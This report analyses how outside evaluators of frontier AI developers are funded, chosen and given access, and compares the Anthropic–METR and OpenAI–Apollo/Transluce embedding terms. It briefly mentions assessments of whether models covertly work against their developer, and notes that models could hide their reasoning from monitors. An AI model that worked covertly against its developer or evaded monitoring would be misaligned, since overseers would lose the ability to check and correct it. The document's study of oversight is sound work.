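Governments can create evaluators by executive decision and change their purpose the same way. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyber attacks. In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on American competitiveness. Neither change required a legislative vote, so a later minister or secretary could presumably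 change the mandate again.

Their international network also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has refocused on the science of evaluation, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Its members represent governments with their own interests, and NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests in the network's discussions.

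An institute can belong to the network without running tests itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined twelve evaluation projects and, for comparison, three joint testing exercises. It cautions that public documents do not show whether members that ran no tests chose not to or were unable to, and suggests that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have specialised by agreement.

A state institute can also pass its authority on to a private company. In February 2025 the American institute, still under its old name, selected Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers, as its first independent evaluator. Under the agreement, developers of any size could have Scale test a model once and then choose whether to share the results with the institutes, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. Four months later Meta, whose models Scale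 might test, bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive to run Meta's AI work. Rules on who may become an evaluator are therefore not enough unless someone must also check the evaluator's ownership later.

The European Union has stronger legal powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, and the developer has no say in who they are. Most outside evaluation in Europe will probably still follow the Code of Practice, which developers sign to help show that they comply with the Act. The Code requires independent evaluation in some cases, but excuses a developer that has searched early and found nobody adequately qualified. A company could use this exception in good faith, since there are few qualified evaluators, or it could ask for qualifications that nobody has. The European Commission's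 *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about what qualifications and standard of independence to require.

### Registration and audit laws

American legislators have proposed several ways to regulate evaluators directly, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys them alongside executive actions and industry plans. The mildest is a public register, as in the 2025 text of California's AB 1405, which would require AI auditors to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency before carrying out audits covered by the bill. The agency would publish information about the auditors and give the public a way to report misconduct. Enrolment would make auditors easier to identify and complain about, but it would not test their competence.

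SB 813 is another California bill from 2025. As introduced, it would let the attorney general designate private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify models, and revoke a designation later. Developers could volunteer for certification by one of these bodies, which would give them a defence in some lawsuits over harm that their AI caused.

The legal defence is a strong payoff rule because it gives developers a reason to accept scrutiny that no law requires. It also gives them a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. If three designated bodies each earn fees from the developers they certify, the strictest may run out of customers. The attorney general could revoke a lax body's designation, but might not notice the problem until after an accident. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly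 built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

Illinois' SB 315 instead puts the duty on the developer, requiring annual audits from 2028. The steady demand for audits might persuade more evaluators to enter a small market. But if developers may choose a new auditor each year, a strict one can lose its client after a single report.

The federal testing process under Executive Order 14409 raises the same problem one step earlier. Such a process needs thresholds to determine which models it covers, and a model below the threshold never reaches an evaluator. People who help set the thresholds can therefore have as much influence as those who choose the testers. Officials have good reason to consult developers, who know most about what their next models will be able to do, but a company that helps set a threshold also has an interest in keeping its models just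 below it.

### Evaluators with other ties to the developer

Accenture fits the AI Evaluator Forum's first condition badly. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed a business group to sell and install Claude for other companies, and they planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). A finding that Claude was unsafe would therefore hurt a product that Accenture's consultants sell. Accenture was also the largest customer for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

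Anthropic also pays for the evaluation. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Even if Anthropic's whole share went to Accenture in fees, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion annual revenue. Accenture has a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), so it could survive losing Anthropic as a client.

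But a large firm can still be influenced by a single client, because the staff who handle that client may depend on it much more than the firm does. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recalls the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning large consulting fees from it. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for non-audit work. That was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered much more to the Houston partners who handled the account and had to decide whether to object. Likewise, the pay and promotion of the Accenture staff working inside Anthropic may matter more than Accenture's total revenue.

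Anthropic admits that paying evaluators directly is a problem. It said it did so because the work was urgent, and that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic was also in talks with METR about embedded work that METR itself would fund.

METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but developers have given it free access to their models and credits for running them. Free use of a model to test it is hard to call a reward, since an auditor does not normally pay to see a client's books. It becomes a reward if the evaluator can also use the credits for other research that it would otherwise have to pay for. In either case, the developer can withdraw the access and credits.

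Donations can also tie an evaluator to AI companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Bak-Coleman makes the broader criticism that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor with shares in Anthropic would not necessarily try to influence a report on the company, but readers cannot consider that risk unless they know about the shares.

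Goodfire has ties to two rival developers. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and in November 2026 it became an assessor at OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it, as Bak-Coleman notes, but the standard's rule against control applies only to the company under evaluation, not to its competitors. By comparison, when the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write medical guidelines, they count a tie to the maker of a competing drug as relevant. An expert with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

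OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz relays. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's leaders value working with more than one developer. The conflict of interest remains, because Goodfire has investors who may want to sell one day, and OpenAI is now known to be a possible buyer. Goodfire's assessments are also meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve models during training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a different service from independently judging whether they are safe.

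### Staff who move between developers and evaluators

The people who know best how to examine a frontier model have often helped build one. Tom Cunningham, for example, left OpenAI for METR, which later credited him in a report that evaluated OpenAI among other companies. Bak-Coleman found no mention of this recent employment in the AEF-1 checklist that accompanied the report. The checklist asks whether staff work for a developer *simultaneously*, so an evaluator can truthfully answer "No" about someone who left a developer last month.

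The same question misses evaluators who are about to join the developer they are assessing. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic before its stock market listing was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer was again "No". METR disclosed the talks anyway in the process section of its report, where Bak-Coleman found them. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably covers job offers too. But the purpose of a checklist is to avoid relying on each evaluator's idea of what is relevant, and job offers seem an obvious thing to ask about.

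Rules in other fields cover older ties. The scientific journal PNAS treats an author's competing interests as relevant if they occurred within 48 months before submission. Auditing rules go beyond disclosure, and since 2002 American law has barred an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked for that firm on the company's audit during the previous year. This minimum gap between working on one side and working on the other is called a cooling-off period.

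A cooling-off period could require engineers who leave a developer to wait, perhaps a year, before evaluating it, and evaluators to wait as long before joining a developer they have assessed. Koivula and Tlaie note that people who join evaluators from AI companies often still have equity they cannot yet cash out. Engineers whose savings depend on a company's share price have an obvious reason to go easy on it, and waiting before they evaluate it would also give them time to sell their shares.

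Restrictions on moving between developers and evaluators would burden a small profession. Someone who has just left a developer knows which records to ask for and which tests the company's staff distrust, but much of that knowledge would be out of date after a year. If evaluators could not move to better-paid jobs afterwards, some people would never become evaluators. A rule covering only the developer they had assessed would be less of a burden than a ban on moving to any developer. If an evaluator discusses a job with the developer during an assessment, a simpler remedy can be for the evaluator to report the talks at once and stop working on that assessment.

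### Evidence from other audit markets

Several reformers want to end the financial link entirely. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. The idea has old precedents. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 German entrepreneurs set up a shared inspection association after a steam boiler exploded in a brewery in 1865. That association became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies, which now test products from cars to medical devices.

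The best evidence on whether such a change makes auditors more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting plants to have an outside audit every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment, published in 2013. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules, while the other 240 continued as before.

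The new rules changed several things at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave some profit. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The researchers' own engineers found that 59% did. Many of the false reports put a plant just below the limit. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from picking more honest auditors.

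Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average (a measure of how much plants' pollution typically varies). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

The experiment supports pooled funding as part of a package. It cannot show what pooled funding would do alone, because every plant under the new rules also got a randomly assigned auditor whose work somebody might check. Credit ratings provide separate evidence that the payer matters. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Moody's were higher. The difference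 disappeared after 1974, when Standard & Poor's also began to charge the companies and its ratings rose.

Two parts of the Gujarat package would be hard to copy for AI. An engineer can climb a chimney and measure the soot again, so a false reading is fairly easy to expose. AI evaluators do not have such a settled measurement. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure a test result holds outside the test's specific setting. A second evaluator could repeat the first one's tests, which would catch made-up or careless results, but if the tests themselves are poor, both evaluators will reach the same wrong answer.

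Random assignment also needs a pool of evaluators who can all do the job. With only a few capable organisations, each with its own speciality, a lottery might send experts on biological weapons to examine a training run for signs of deception. A clearinghouse could draw lots within each speciality once there were enough evaluators. Until then, it could at least choose the evaluator itself instead of letting the developer choose.

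In Gujarat, the plants also had to admit whichever auditor arrived. METR already works without fees from developers but still depends on them for access. If a fund paid every evaluator but developers still chose them, evaluators would no longer depend on developers for payment but would still have to worry about being invited back. Pooled funding would therefore work best if developers also had to admit the evaluator that the fund selects.

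Public funding makes an evaluator less dependent on the developer but more dependent on the government. A state institute doesn't need to please a company to pay its staff, but its budget and mandate can change with an election. Ministers who want domestic AI companies to succeed may not welcome a report that damages one. Having several funders, with fixed terms and no power over conclusions, would make it harder for any one of them to punish an evaluator. It would also partly address the concern of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who welcomed embedded evaluators in September but cautioned that a handful of entities should not control oversight.

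## The terms on which evaluators get access and publish

After a developer admits an evaluator, the two must still agree on what the evaluator may examine, whom it may talk to and what it may publish. At Larkfield, the only terms were that the evaluator had ten working days and reported to the chief executive alone. Real agreements are longer, and in late 2026 some evaluators began to publish the main terms of theirs.

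### The September pledges and the October negotiations

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same and that its evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

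Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had worked out the terms on which evaluators would get access and publish. When Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, it wrote that embedded evaluators would be able to observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. It also acknowledged that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these included giving the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

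In the private talks, the companies' starting positions seem to have been far from the pledges. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that as recently as 5 October they still wanted strict editorial control. They worried that evaluators working inside one company would carry its secrets to another. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators. Another was to ban anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This ban would reduce leaks but also make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

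One of Reuters' anonymous sources said Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

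OpenAI's denial and the sources' account may both be accurate. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such a clause does not give the developer the right to approve the whole report, but almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential. If the developer also decides what counts as confidential, it can use the clause much like a veto.

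### The two arrangements in outline

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give METR employee-like access. METR is the only evaluator in the top level of a three-tier system, which Reuters described the same day:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
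- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact parts of a report, and the evaluators may challenge the redactions publicly.
- In the top tier, they have similar publication rights and much wider access.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. This tier does not fit Amodei's pledge, because evaluators in it need permission to publish and are therefore under editorial control. Anthropic justifies the tier by saying that new evaluators first have to learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. That is a fair reason to check an evaluator's first report, but a weaker one for checking later reports. Anthropic also decides who moves up a tier, which gives evaluators another reason to be lenient.

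OpenAI negotiated separately with each of its four assessors and announced the arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and has preliminarily agreed with OpenAI to assess the company's monitoring as well. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will publish some of what it learns.

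### Scoping

An assessment's scope determines which questions the evaluator may try to answer. At Anthropic, METR can report on the company's risks, incidents and practices, which covers most of what an outsider might want to know. Apollo's access at OpenAI is limited to agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If Apollo's researchers saw signs of trouble in another model, they would presumably need OpenAI's agreement to investigate.

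A small team with six weeks can give a clear answer to one narrow question, but may only form impressions if it tries to look at everything. However, readers may mistake a good result on a narrow question for approval of the whole company. For example, Transluce could find that OpenAI's alignment evaluations are excellent without learning whether executives act on the results.

METR's assessment at OpenAI is a compromise. OpenAI selected the training run, but within that run and the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and can revise its searches and experiments as it goes. Choosing the largest run makes it harder for OpenAI to steer METR towards a model that the company already knew to be well behaved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR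 had proposed in October.

### Access to models and data

Most outside evaluators have only "black-box" access, which lets them see a model's answers but not its internal workings. "White-box" access would let them study those workings. Embedded evaluators also need records of how the company trained, tested and used the model, because a model's answers may not reveal that a safeguard failed during training.

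Evaluators can get some of these records without being embedded. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. This works well when the evaluator knows what to ask, but an evaluator who can search internal systems may also find problems nobody thought to ask about.

The six METR staff working at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the model's design). Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, since METR's staff may also work with other developers. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company says it will generally try to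 share these details after internal approval if the stakes are high enough.

Excluding customer data and legal advice does little harm to most safety assessments, but architecture can be directly relevant to risk. For example, a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. That would weaken any safeguard that relies on reading what the model writes, and an evaluator who did not know about the design might overrate the safeguard.

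Other METR researchers cannot see the embedded team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, Clubic reports. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but the team's six members can't easily ask a colleague outside the team to check a difficult judgement.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give its assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in its training). Each assessor's access depends on its task. Apollo can study the results of training runs, including the model's reasoning and the rewards it received, and can query checkpoints.

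OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo would find a breach hard to prove, because it can't see the withheld information and so can't judge OpenAI's reason for withholding it.

Good evaluators sometimes notice when records are missing. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI for an investigation that was planned to last two days. It took six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They noticed the gaps because the records they already had did not fit together, and they might not have noticed if a whole category of records had been missing.

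Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, including at least one that otherwise only OpenAI's staff can use. Transluce may read the models' raw reasoning, selected evaluations, many transcripts from training and testing, and safety case documents. It can request more during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant each request. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI more reason to avoid unreasonable refusals.

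### Talks with staff

Employees know things that a company's documents may leave out, such as which tests they distrust and which warnings their managers ignored. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can also ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

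A list of approved employees can leave out everyone who knows about a problem, even if the company chooses the names honestly. Suppose 200 people work on a model, five of them know about a serious flaw, and the company approves 20 of the 200 at random. The chance that the list includes at least one of the five is only about 41%. If managers leave out people they consider difficult, the chance is probably lower. If all 200 could approach the evaluator in private, the evaluator would learn of the flaw as long as one of the five was willing to speak.

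OpenAI has some reason to limit these conversations. An employee might reveal a trade secret that has nothing to do with safety, and interviews take engineers' time away from fixing the problems they describe. Asking Apollo to involve OpenAI also helps the company track which secrets have left which team. But an employee who wants to report her manager's mistake is unlikely to do so if her employer hears about the conversation first. METR's own proposal, published on 14 October, asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

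### Checking facts and attestation

Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that his team switched off a monitoring tool for three days during a training run. If the researcher finds the gap in the monitoring records, she could report it on that evidence, subject to redaction. If the records are unclear or OpenAI has withheld them, she can ask OpenAI to attest to what the engineer said. Apollo can then report the fact only if OpenAI agrees, but it may disclose a refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes.

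Attestation protects readers from mistakes. An engineer may have misunderstood why the tool was off, or known only about her own team's part of the system. The company will also find it harder to disown a statement it has formally confirmed.

However, attestation gives the developer a say over the facts it may least want to confirm. The company also learns from a request for attestation what someone has said. If only a few approved employees knew about the monitoring tool, their managers could probably guess who had mentioned it. The right to report a refusal reduces the first problem, because readers will wonder what OpenAI did not want to confirm. It doesn't protect the engineer from being identified, so she may decide in advance not to talk.

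### Redaction and disputes

A redaction right is a developer's contractual power to remove material from an evaluator's report. Anthropic may redact reports by METR's embedded team only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on in advance. METR can publicly question a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. It can also say whether it considers the redaction justified.

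These terms were new for METR. Three weeks after the October announcement, METR published its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In it, METR stated that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This right is much broader than one limited to a short list, because nearly all of an embedded evaluator's evidence is non-public.

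OpenAI's terms are closer to the broader version. The company can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property "and other non-public information". It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. A developer could still object to a damaging finding on one of the permitted grounds. For example, details of a failed safeguard are often both embarrassing and useful to an attacker, and even the developer may not know which concern mattered more in its decision to object.

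The procedure for resolving disputes therefore matters as much as the permitted grounds. Transluce's staff first take a dispute to their contact at OpenAI, and can then go to executives and to the OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee. They can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee can overrule those executives, but it is still part of OpenAI. The announcement gives no rule for what happens if Transluce and the committee still disagree. As the landing-slot experiments showed, such a rule can decide the outcome, because the side it favors has little reason to compromise.

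Under its arrangement with METR, Anthropic appears to have the final say on redactions within the agreed categories, though METR is free to criticise those decisions. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the bank examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Unlike a bank, Anthropic can choose its examiners and negotiate what they may see, and METR can't order it to change its behaviour as a bank regulator could. But METR will publish its findings, while American bank examiners normally keep theirs confidential, so the public may learn more from METR's work even though METR has less power.

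### Publication

METR does not need Anthropic's approval for its findings about risks, incidents or practices at the company. Apollo plans two reports, each covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions Apollo couldn't assess. Transluce has editorial control over its report, except that OpenAI can make redactions and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

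That restriction matters because a developer's most capable model is often one it hasn't released. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but the public will read only about released ones. The committee, which has formal power over releases, will receive the complete, unredacted findings, including the results for internal models. Outsiders won't be able to tell whether it acts on them.

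OpenAI's protocols provide for "responsible disclosure periods" before an evaluator publishes. The practice comes from computer security, where someone who discovers a flaw gives its owner time to fix it before making it public. A delay makes sense for a method of getting around a safeguard, but less sense for a finding that the company ignored its own policy, which nobody could exploit. A long delay could also make a report useless for judging a release, since the model might already have a successor by the time the report comes out.

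The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms.

| Stage | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 | 13 November 2026 |
| Team and length | Six staff; access had begun by the announcement | Six staff for four months | Embedded staff approved by OpenAI; six weeks from early December |
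| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Agreed claims, specific models and set periods | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
| Models and data | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Relevant code, data, training results and checkpoints; OpenAI may withhold information on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
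| Talks with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with colleagues | OpenAI selects the staff; Apollo may suggest names | Not among the terms that Transluce lists |
| Checking what staff say | Anthropic's announcement has no attestation rule as far as press reports show | Independent evidence or OpenAI's attestation | Not among the terms that Transluce lists |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
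| Disputes | METR may question redactions publicly | Apollo may explain how redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions | OpenAI contact, executives, then the safety and security committee; Transluce may disclose a meaningful effect on its conclusions |
| Publication | No veto over findings | Two reports | One report, on released models only; the committee receives the full findings |

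### Whether OpenAI's terms meet Altman's pledge

Critics quickly compared the November announcement with what Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She asked people to imagine being an employee who could talk about the company only with approved colleagues.

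Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each assessor and had the final say on much of what they would investigate. It also pointed to METR's October proposal, which said evaluators of unreleased models would ideally have a level of access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

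Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they were getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models that its researchers use, and that these were the most important for assessing the main safety claims. OpenAI did not claim that the assessors had all the access an employee has. The spokesperson Gaby Raila said there were no standards for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access and disclosure.

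Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "employee-like", since some employees can see far more than others. An accountant at OpenAI presumably can't query unreleased checkpoints, so in that respect Apollo will have more access than many employees. Anthropic avoided some of this ambiguity by comparing METR's access with that of its own risk assessment teams. The AI Evaluator Forum likewise asked for the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

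OpenAI's terms fall short by that more sensible comparison, because a senior safety researcher at the company does not need permission for each conversation with a colleague. Transluce confirms this for its own pilot, stating that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". This is stronger evidence than a critic's complaint because Transluce has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

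OpenAI may still keep the pledge. It and Transluce plan a more complete assessment in early 2027 with "broader and deeper embedded access", although they haven't finalised the details. Mowshowitz is worried because OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord, which did not specify how independent reviews should work, and didn't mention Altman's much stronger promise. He suspects that the company is retreating from that promise, but hopes the pilots will lead to its fulfilment. He still welcomes them, because nobody was forcing OpenAI to run them. The clearest test will be whether next year's agreements let at least one evaluator speak freely to staff and search internal records for itself.

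### The right to describe one's own limits

METR, Apollo and Transluce may all tell readers about important restrictions on their work. METR said its report on Anthropic would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work", according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1.

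The right to mention redactions changes what readers can learn, even when they can't see what was removed. Suppose outside evaluators carry out 100 assessments and find a serious problem in 20. In 15 of those 20, the developer's redactions remove every sign of the problem. The developer also redacts important evidence from ten of the 80 assessments that found nothing serious. If evaluators may not mention redactions, 95 reports look reassuring, and 15 of them (about 16%) conceal a serious problem.

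If every evaluator must instead disclose when redactions affected its conclusions, 70 of the 95 reassuring reports carry no such notice, and all 70 are accurate. Of the 25 with a notice, 15 (60%) conceal a problem. Readers can therefore trust the 70 and question the other 25.

The notice also gives developers with nothing to hide a reason to redact less. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that when sellers can easily prove the quality of a product, buyers should assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. The argument is weaker for AI, because a developer may have a good reason to keep even reassuring evidence secret, such as protecting a safeguard from attackers.

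The notice is much more useful if it is specific. If all 95 reports carried the same standard warning that the evaluator "did not have access to all relevant information", readers could not use it to tell the reports apart. A notice such as "OpenAI declined our request for the monitoring records of one training run, so we could not test this claim" would identify the gap and give a journalist or a regulator something to ask the company about.

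Even when a report describes precisely what evidence is missing, readers still lack that evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for the public to rely on judgements whose basis it cannot see. Developers rarely make standardised safety claims that others could simply verify, and good results on alignment tests may only show that the model learned in training to do well on those tests. Readers would learn little more from a short opinion that a model is safe than that the evaluator was satisfied, whereas an accountant can sign a short opinion on a company's accounts because readers know which standards she applied.

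Anthropic agrees that evaluators should publish evidence as well as reasoned conclusions, but argues that some facts would help malicious actors or expose commercial secrets. Cotra's argument allows developers to withhold some of those facts, but it implies that each redaction does harm beyond the report itself, because other researchers cannot check the method, improve it or turn it into a standard.

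The right to describe limits also has no effect on a developer that doesn't mind the criticism. METR can say publicly that Anthropic has redacted too much, but it can't order the company to restore what it removed or to delay a release until it does. Transluce writes that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight". It says it will continue to do fully public research, investigate incidents, and support efforts to get access for other researchers.

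## What outside assessments have shown and had to withhold

METR's study of research speed at Anthropic is probably the most revealing outside assessment of a frontier developer so far, and one of the most heavily redacted. METR published it on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do the research.

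### The evidence METR saw

The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse data.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which included test scores for unreleased models, past estimates of the efficiency of its algorithms, figures on computing power and headcount, and surveys of how much AI helped each team. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on agreed topics that excluded particularly sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring the speed-up from AI met METR often and gave feedback on its analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant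 information because it was too sensitive.

Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and never asked for access to the unreleased models. METR therefore analyzed Anthropic's measurements rather than testing the models itself, and a mistake in the company's test scores could have carried over into METR's results.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

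METR's main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score so that models several years apart can be compared. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

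The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on METR's analytical choices, such as its assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about difficulty give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do.

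The result also depends on the earlier rate of progress. If Anthropic's models improved by 10 points a year during an unusually slow period, but would normally have improved by 12, then a rise of 19 points is only about 1.6 times the normal rate. METR lists a slow early period among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Another reason is that the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and models may be improving less at open-ended work. But further automation of research could make the true acceleration higher than the estimate.

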